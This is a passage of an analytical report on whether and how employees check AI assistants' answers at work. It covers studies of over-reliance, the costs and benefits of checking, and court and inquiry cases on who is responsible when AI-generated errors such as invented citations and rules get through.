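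Participants could have checked these answers with a minute's thought and no documents, so lack of access and the effort of checking explain little of the failure. But puzzles are not much like office work. A wrong answer to a puzzle affects only a small payment, and an employee who has once booked the wrong hotel may be more careful.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, reports a survey of 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of real tasks and reported thinking critically about the AI's output in about 60% of them. They did so less when they were confident in the AI and more when they were confident in their own ability to do the task. Their reasons for not checking included low stakes, lack of time and not knowing enough to judge the answer.

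The study relied on self-reports, and people may notice effort more when a task goes badly. Still, confidence in one's own skill plausibly affects whether people check answers. This is worrying for knowledge sharing because newcomers, who gained a lot from the tool in customer support, have the least knowledge to judge an assistant's answers with.

Senior staff also act on wrong AI answers. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by GWI, a market research company, in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses. The leaders decided for themselves what counted as major, and the survey did not cover decisions based on bad advice from people, so the figure can't show that AI made their decisions worse.

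### Whether links prompt checking

A link to the source helps only if somebody opens it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to search pages that showed one. Many of those searches were trivial, and people probably open links more often when their job depends on the answer. But Pew recorded what people did, and its figure is far below the 56% who told the Melbourne researchers that they usually verify.

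Links can also raise trust by themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even randomly chosen ones, but trust was lower among those who opened the citations. An employee who sees "£180" with a link may therefore feel that the figure has already been checked.

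Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on the model's wrong answers when it provided sources. However, an explanation made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

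The two results are compatible. Ding and colleagues asked how much people trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people followed it. Kim and colleagues' participants had only to answer the question, and they had reason to look at the sources. Links seem to help people who already tend to check and to reassure those who don't. A firm can find out which group its employees belong to by logging how often they open links, especially when the answer is wrong.

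### When a check is worth its cost

Large British employers estimate that their staff spend 2 hours 30 minutes a week checking or redoing AI output and 2 hours 41 minutes using the tools, the technology news site DIGIT reports. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* describes the survey behind these estimates, which the pollster Censuswide conducted for the software company UnlikelyAI. UnlikelyAI puts the cost at more than £29 billion a year. It reached that figure by multiplying a guess by the size of the workforce, and it counted all checking as waste, though some of it must have prevented losses.

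In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, explains why checking is tiring. She says people usually know when something they are making is finished, but it is less obvious when to stop verifying. The person checking doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it might look like. Wilkins's conclusion that AI is more trouble than it is worth goes too far, at least for customer support, where agents worked faster with an AI tool even counting any time they spent checking its suggestions.

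Whether a particular check pays is a matter of arithmetic. If an answer is wrong with probability $p$, a check catches a share $r$ of errors, an error costs $L$ and the check costs $c$, then the check is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,L>c$$

Suppose a check takes a few minutes and costs £5, catches 60% of errors, and an uncaught error costs £400.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Average loss prevented per check | Gain or loss after the £5 cost |
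|---|---|---|
| 19% | £45.60 | £40.60 |
| 5% | £12.00 | £7.00 |
| 1% | £2.40 | −£2.60 |

The first row uses the error rate from the earlier example, in which the assistant is right 81% of the time. Employees using a tool like that should check almost everything that matters. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.1%. Below that, on these figures, an employee is justified in trusting an answer without this check, even if it turns out to be wrong, because the expected savings are too small to justify the check.

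A more accurate tool that nobody checks may also leave fewer errors than a less accurate one whose answers are all checked. Out of 10,000 answers, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time makes 500 errors, and 200 remain after every answer is checked. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors before any checking.

The trouble lies in treating every error as a £400 error. Suppose that 99 of those 100 errors cost £400 each and one, perhaps a misread clause in a large contract, costs £100,000. The average error then costs £1,396, and a check prevents an average loss of

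$$0.01\times0.6\times1396\approx£8.38$$

The check is now worth more than its £5 cost. But an employee could use the tool for years and meet only cheap errors before the one in the contract, and would learn from experience that checking is a waste of time. Checking all 10,000 answers would cost £50,000. It is much cheaper to check only the answers to questions where an error could be ruinous, such as those about contracts.

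The person who checks an answer often isn't the one who benefits. Suppose an employee bears only a tenth of the £400 loss from an error and the firm bears the rest. Even at a 5% error rate, the check then saves the employee an average of £1.20 for £5 worth of effort. The employee will skip a check that would have gained the firm an average of £7, unless the firm gives people time for checking and counts it as part of the job.

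Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among overlapping objects on a screen, much as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same thing happens with AI answers, the catch rate will fall below 60% as the tools improve. At a 1% error rate and a 40% catch rate, the average check in the original example prevents a loss of only £1.60.

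### A second AI as checker

Some business leaders now have one AI tool check another's output, according to Woollacott, whose headline calls this an accident waiting to happen. The practice is attractive because a model can read an answer and its sources in seconds for a few pence and, unlike a person, doesn't get bored after checking many of them.

The main weakness is that two models may make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a firm, two models may also share errors because they read the same documents. If the search returns only the 2024 policy, a second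 model will confirm that the limit is £180 because that is the limit in that policy.

Suppose the first tool is wrong 5% of the time. A checker that catches 70% of errors would leave 1.5% of answers wrong if its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. If half the errors come from an outdated document that both models read, it catches none of those and 70% of the rest. The share of wrong answers left is then

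$$2.5\%+0.3\times2.5\%=3.25\%$$

An employee who checks answers will also flag some correct ones. If 95% of answers are correct, and the employee flags 10% of those and 35% of the wrong ones, they will wrongly flag 9.5% of all answers and rightly flag 1.75%. About five in six flags will therefore be false alarms.

Even with these handicaps, using a second AI makes more financial sense than checking by hand. Suppose a person spends £5 looking into each alarm and recognises every real error among them. When the first tool is wrong 1% of the time, checking by hand loses £2.60 an answer. With a second AI, people look at only about 10% of answers. This costs an average of 51p an answer and catches errors that would have cost £1.40 an answer, so the firm gains almost 90p an answer before it pays for the checker. But this gain depends on people taking the alarms seriously, and employees may soon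 dismiss them all because about 97% are false at that error rate.

An AI check works best on narrow questions. Asking a second model whether an answer is right mostly tests whether the answer looks right. It is better to ask the model to search for any document on hotel limits dated after the one cited, which could find the amendment that the first tool missed. Hiding the first answer from the second model also helps, because the model must then work out its own figure before the software compares the two. Ordinary software is cheaper and more reliable than a model for exact checks, such as whether £210 appears in the cited text. The earlier tests of entailment models and GPT-5.4 showed that broader judgements need more caution.

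The interface should also describe exactly what the second model did. If random citations can raise people's trust, a badge reading "verified by AI" may well do the same. A label such as "No newer policy found in the finance folder" is more accurate, and it shows the employee that the model didn't check the chat messages.

### Making checks cheaper

Lowering the cost of a check does as much to make checking worthwhile as raising the stakes. If an employee can check an answer for £1 instead of £5, the break-even error rate in the example falls from 2.1% to 0.4%, and checking is worthwhile even with the tool that is wrong only 1% of the time. One way to lower the cost is to highlight the relevant sentence in its document, as Bloomberg's system does. The tool should also show the document's date and owner beside the answer. An employee who sees "£180 (policy of March 2024)" has a reason to doubt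 the answer without clicking on anything.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) gives experimental support for this. Participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did little to reduce over-reliance when reading them took as much effort as solving the maze. They helped more when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to see. The one sentence that sets the hotel limit would therefore probably do more good under the answer than a long paragraph of reasoning.

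Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had some participants decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the AI's advice did, but participants liked them least. Few employees would tolerate having to guess every hotel limit before the assistant showed it. The method suits infrequent, important decisions, such as which brand to invest in. A consultant who had first written down a view based on the interview notes would at least have noticed that the AI disagreed.

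Checking a random sample of answers gives a firm an estimate of the error rate, which managers and employees need to tell whether they are above or below the break-even point. It can also reveal that accuracy has dropped after a reorganisation of the files, which people who have stopped checking would be slow to notice. Sampling is poor value as a way of preventing losses, however. If a firm checks one in twenty of its 10,000 answers, that costs £2,500, and at a 1% error rate it finds only about three errors.

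Firms could also borrow a technique from airports, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An assistant could occasionally show a wrong hotel limit and correct it before anyone made a booking. The firm could then replace the assumed 60% catch rate with a measured one. Employees would have to know about the practice in advance, and the software would have to withdraw every planted error, since any that remained would add to the firm's mistakes.

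## Who is responsible for errors

Suppose the guide for new staff still gives the hotel limit as £250, without saying that it applies to only one client. A recruit asks the company assistant for the limit, gets "£250" with a link to the guide, and books three nights at that price to visit a client whose limit is £210. Finance refuses to pay the extra £120. The firm now has to decide who pays it, who corrects the guide and who, if anyone, should be reprimanded, and these may be different people.

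| Who | What they control | When the hotel error is mainly theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who used the answer | Whether to check it | They knew they had to check, and the link would have shown the mistake |
| Owner of the source document | Its wording, and whether it stays in use | They left the guide unchanged after somebody reported it |
| Manager who set the rules | Who may publish AI-written text, and how much time staff have for checks | They let the assistant rewrite the guide without review |
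| The firm | The choice of tool, training and dealings with outsiders | It introduced the assistant without testing it on the firm's own files |
| The tool's supplier | The model and the search software | The tool gave £250 although every document it retrieved gave £210 |

The recruit has a good defence, because opening the link would only have confirmed the £250 and the firm wrote the guide for people who don't yet know the rules. It would be fair for the firm to pay the £120, the guide's owner to restore the missing condition, and the manager to stop the assistant from publishing rewritten pages that nobody has read. The recruit would have less of an excuse if finance had emailed everyone the correct limit that morning.

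Senior managers also tend to spread responsibility. In *Exploring employees' accountability in knowledge management systems enhanced by generative artificial intelligence*, Strelau (2024) gave 22 senior managers in Poland an imaginary case in which an AI system invents missing data and a manager makes a bad decision as a result. They could name more than one party as responsible. Nobody named the supplier, but fourteen named the person who made the decision, nine the team that introduced the system, and six whoever had chosen to adopt it, often the chief executive or the board.

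The sample included no rank-and-file employees, despite the title. The decision-maker in the scenario was also a manager, so the result only weakly supports blaming a recruit who books a hotel. Respondents rated their familiarity with generative AI at 2.95 out of 5 on average. In *Challenges of applying generative AI in knowledge management*, Strelau (2025) reviewed 14 academic articles and listed unclear responsibility for AI-based decisions among 17 challenges. The review shows that researchers discuss the problem but does not measure how often firms face it.

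### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer doesn't have to work out which part of a firm made a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Rivers (2024) applied this principle to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused a refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel.

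The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy. Anyone at the airline who compared the two would have found the contradiction. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy there. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another, and shouldn't have to check them against each other. The airline also denied liability for information from its chatbot, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

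The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the firm owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. An airline that regularly compared its chatbot's replies with its policies would therefore have a better defence. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether well-drafted terms could have protected it. The exchange was shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, but Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

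A firm can reasonably expect more checking from its employees than from its customers, because it can train employees and pay them for the time it takes.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review whether the system behind its welfare compliance rules worked as intended. CFO Dive, a finance news site, reports that the contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. An outside researcher then noticed that it cited work that didn't exist, as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the price is in US dollars).

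Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show how the errors arose. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the journalist who alerted the department, cited it for a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument. Deloitte later said that staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

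Anyone who had looked up the two books would have found the problem. Deloitte acknowledged that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about AI use. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for the faulty references without mentioning that AI had caused them. In a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes".

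The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte did. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the department had paid for advice it could trace to evidence, and its deputy secretary wrote that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis.

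### Copilot and West Midlands Police

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council body, on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group decided to exclude the visiting fans. The police evidence included a false statement from Microsoft Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee of MPs traces how it got there in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), as does Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police forces, in a letter titled *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*.

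| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A police commander sends the group a letter containing false claims, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides to exclude Maccabi fans |
| 24 October | A written police report cites a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match did not come from an AI search |
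| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI |
| 12 January | He writes to correct this: the match came from Copilot |

The force had specialists who should have checked the report. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing it. A search of West Ham's past fixtures would also have revealed the error.

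The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report eight days later. But the group planned to use that report to reconsider the ban, and the letter of 10 October already contained AI-sourced claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam. AI explains only part of the failure. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment. The chief constable told MPs that one inflated figure, the number of Dutch police deployed, was a "professional assumption".

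The staff member's use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised, and senior officers didn't know about it at first. By 6 January others in the force knew, but nobody had told the chief constable. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for not looking into the evidence after MPs asked him about AI in December.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, is investigating five people. According to IOPC (2026), a staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. A senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the briefing was accurate, and the former chief constable may not have scrutinised it enough. Two other senior officers face lesser allegations. The watchdog is examining each person's part, not just the original search, and has not decided whether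 any of them has a case to answer.

### Two supervisors approve an invented rule

The clearest recent failure of sign-off involved Pinsent Masons, an international law firm. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) describes a routine application to the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a colleague. On 20 March 2026, the court asked what power it had to release a departing liquidator from liability. The firm replied on 30 March with the text of rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, which, as quoted, expressly gave the court that power.

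Mullen, the judge, looked up the rule on the government's legislation website. Rule 12.37(5) actually concerns who may apply to replace an administrator, and the quoted words didn't appear anywhere in the insolvency rules.

The Law Gazette reports that a junior lawyer put the court's question to the firm's own AI tool and had it draft the reply. The output included a warning that the tool was not "fully confident" of its interpretation, but the junior still didn't check the rule. A supervising solicitor and a partner both reviewed the letter and approved it within about two hours. The solicitor knew that the junior sometimes used AI, but not that they had used it for this application. The partner didn't know the junior used AI at all.

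When the judge asked for an explanation, the junior used the AI tool to draft the reply too. In it, the firm told the court that the wording was a "summary conclusion" and not meant as a quotation, although the first letter had introduced it with "which provides as follows". Mullen found the second letter misleading as well. The judge wanted the ruling to serve as a public admonishment, but considered contempt proceedings disproportionate. Pinsent Masons apologised, referred itself to the solicitors' regulator and paid its former client's costs, including the cost of finding new lawyers.

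Lawyers in England already had a clear duty to check. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court ruled in June 2025 that this duty applies to lawyers who use AI for research and to lawyers who rely on the work of others who used it. The court compared this with relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. It also required managing partners and other leaders of the profession to take "practical and effective measures" against misuse. The junior, the two supervisors and the firm's leaders can therefore all be at fault for the same invented rule. An employee who books a hotel has no such professional duty, and their employer's rules mostly determine what they have to check.

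### When the supplier is liable

Courts have so far reached different results on whether suppliers are liable. In June 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI search summaries. The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) reports that the judges treated the summary as a statement in its own right and held Google liable even though readers could have researched further. According to ASIS, the association of security professionals, the court also decided that a notice advising users to verify the information did not protect the company. The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal.

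In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the developer of a chatbot, and neither side appealed. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, a user had asked about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot repeated the error and "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if its answer proved wrong. The user sued, but Chinese courts ask whether the developer was at fault, and an incorrect answer alone does not establish that.

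The Munich case was about damage to reputation, whereas the Hangzhou user had relied on an answer about an address. A firm that loses money because its assistant gave the wrong hotel limit is more like the Hangzhou user, although its contract with the supplier may give it other rights. If the £180 figure came from a policy the firm forgot to withdraw, the supplier has a simple defence, because the software accurately reported what was in the firm's files.

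### The lawyer in Beijing

A firm may also struggle to hold an employee responsible for breaking a rule it never explained. *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes such a case, decided by a court in Beijing's Chaoyang district. Ms Wu, a lawyer at an insurance company, had processed internal files with an outside AI tool that a manager had recommended. The company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information-security rules. The court ordered the company to continue her contract and to pay her lost wages, performance pay and the rest of her year-end bonus.

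Zhou Yuan, a law scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave the newspaper several reasons why Wu's conduct was not a serious breach. Wu was trying to improve the work and was following a manager's recommendation. The company had not clearly banned using AI for office work or provided training on it, and no information leaked. The court may have weighed these points differently.

The case concerned confidentiality, but the same reasoning could apply to a wrong answer. If a manager recommends the company assistant for travel questions and nobody tells staff to check the date of the policy, the firm has weak grounds for punishing someone who trusts the answer "£180". However, Zhou also warned that an employee who passes on false AI output without reviewing it, and so causes the employer a loss, may be dismissed for their own fault.

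### What firms require and whether it works

Firms have responded with training, disclosure rules, logs, lists of permitted uses and sign-off by a named person. The 22 managers in Strelau's study suggested 24 safeguards, most often thorough testing before launch (six managers) and a special unit to introduce the system (five). Three proposed training for staff, and two wanted a second or third person to approve decisions. Strelau did not test whether any of these proposals reduces errors.

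A list of permitted uses at least prevents the kind of dispute that arose in Beijing. An employee of a Beijing bank told Workers' Daily that his employer has such a list, along with confidentiality rules and inspections, and that staff more or less know what they may do. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy*, by O'Keefe, Young and Morris, offers American employers a template policy with an acknowledgement form for employees. A signed form is good evidence that the firm told the employee the rules. But a list of approved tools does little for accuracy, since the junior at Pinsent Masons was using the firm's own.

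The evidence on training is mixed. In the large survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, employees who knew more about AI examined its output more critically, but they may already have been more careful. In the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who had a short training session did no better on the misleading task than those who had only the tool. Training that has people look up every reference might work better than a talk about hallucinations.

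Disclosure rules help only if people follow them, and Deloitte's staff did not. When nearly everyone uses AI, a statement that someone used it is of limited use to a reviewer. Mullen advised junior lawyers to tell their supervisors not only whether they used AI in their research but also whether they have checked its output. From the note "AI draft, rule 12.37(5) not checked", for example, a supervisor would know which rule to look up.

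Logs let people find out afterwards who did what, though they can't stop an error. Mullen read the junior's exchanges with the AI tool and saw where the false rule came from and that nobody had questioned it. The police inquiry had no such record of a crucial video meeting with Dutch officers. Nobody had recorded it, and the officer who took notes by hand had thrown them away, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

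Sign-off has a poor record in these cases, but they are a biased sample. Courts and inquiries examine the errors that got through, and firms have little reason to publicise errors that a partner caught in time. To find out how well a check works, a firm could require it for a randomly chosen half of its outgoing documents and later count the errors in both halves.

### Sign-off without time to check

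Employees may object that sign-off just gives the firm somebody to blame. Suppose a manager wants a named person to approve 40 AI answers a day, and a proper check takes six minutes per answer, or four hours in total. If the manager allows only one hour, the employee can check ten answers, and the signatures on the other 30 are no evidence that those answers are correct.

The earlier arithmetic on checking shows why extra time may do more than extra blame. Let $s$ be the share of a loss that falls on the employee, $prL$ the average loss that a check prevents, as before, and $c$ the effort the check costs the employee. Checking is then in the employee's interest when

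$$s\,p\,r\,L>c$$

In the earlier example, $prL$ was £12 at a 5% error rate. If a check takes £5 worth of the employee's effort, because it means staying late, they must bear more than 42% of the loss for checking to be worthwhile to them. Sign-off is meant to raise $s$, since a person whose name is on a bad answer risks a reprimand or worse. Setting aside working hours for checks lowers $c$ instead. If a check then takes only £1 worth of effort, the threshold falls to about 8%, so even someone who bears a tenth of the loss has reason to check.

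Heavier penalties also make people less willing to admit what they did, especially if they expect to be dismissed for using an AI tool. In the police and Pinsent Masons cases, senior people did not know that a colleague had used AI, and each organisation then made matters worse by giving a false account of the error.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the check is quick. Mullen accepted that the lawyers had probably been under pressure, but held that this did not excuse their failure to check what they sent to the court. The firm had taken ten days to answer the court's first question, and looking up one rule takes a minute or two. Someone who has to confirm that none of 500 old contracts lets a client cancel early has a much better excuse.

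A signature is also more useful if it records what the person checked. Cristofaro et al. (2026) argue that AI systems influence a firm's evidence and its memory of past decisions without being accountable for them, so a person has to be responsible for the justification for a decision. For the hotel limit, the signer might write "Checked against the 2026 amendment; finance confirmed there is no exception for this client". If there was no time to check, the record should show that and the name of the manager who set the deadline. A manager who allows one hour for four hours of checking has decided that 30 of the 40 answers will go out unchecked, and should be held responsible for that decision.
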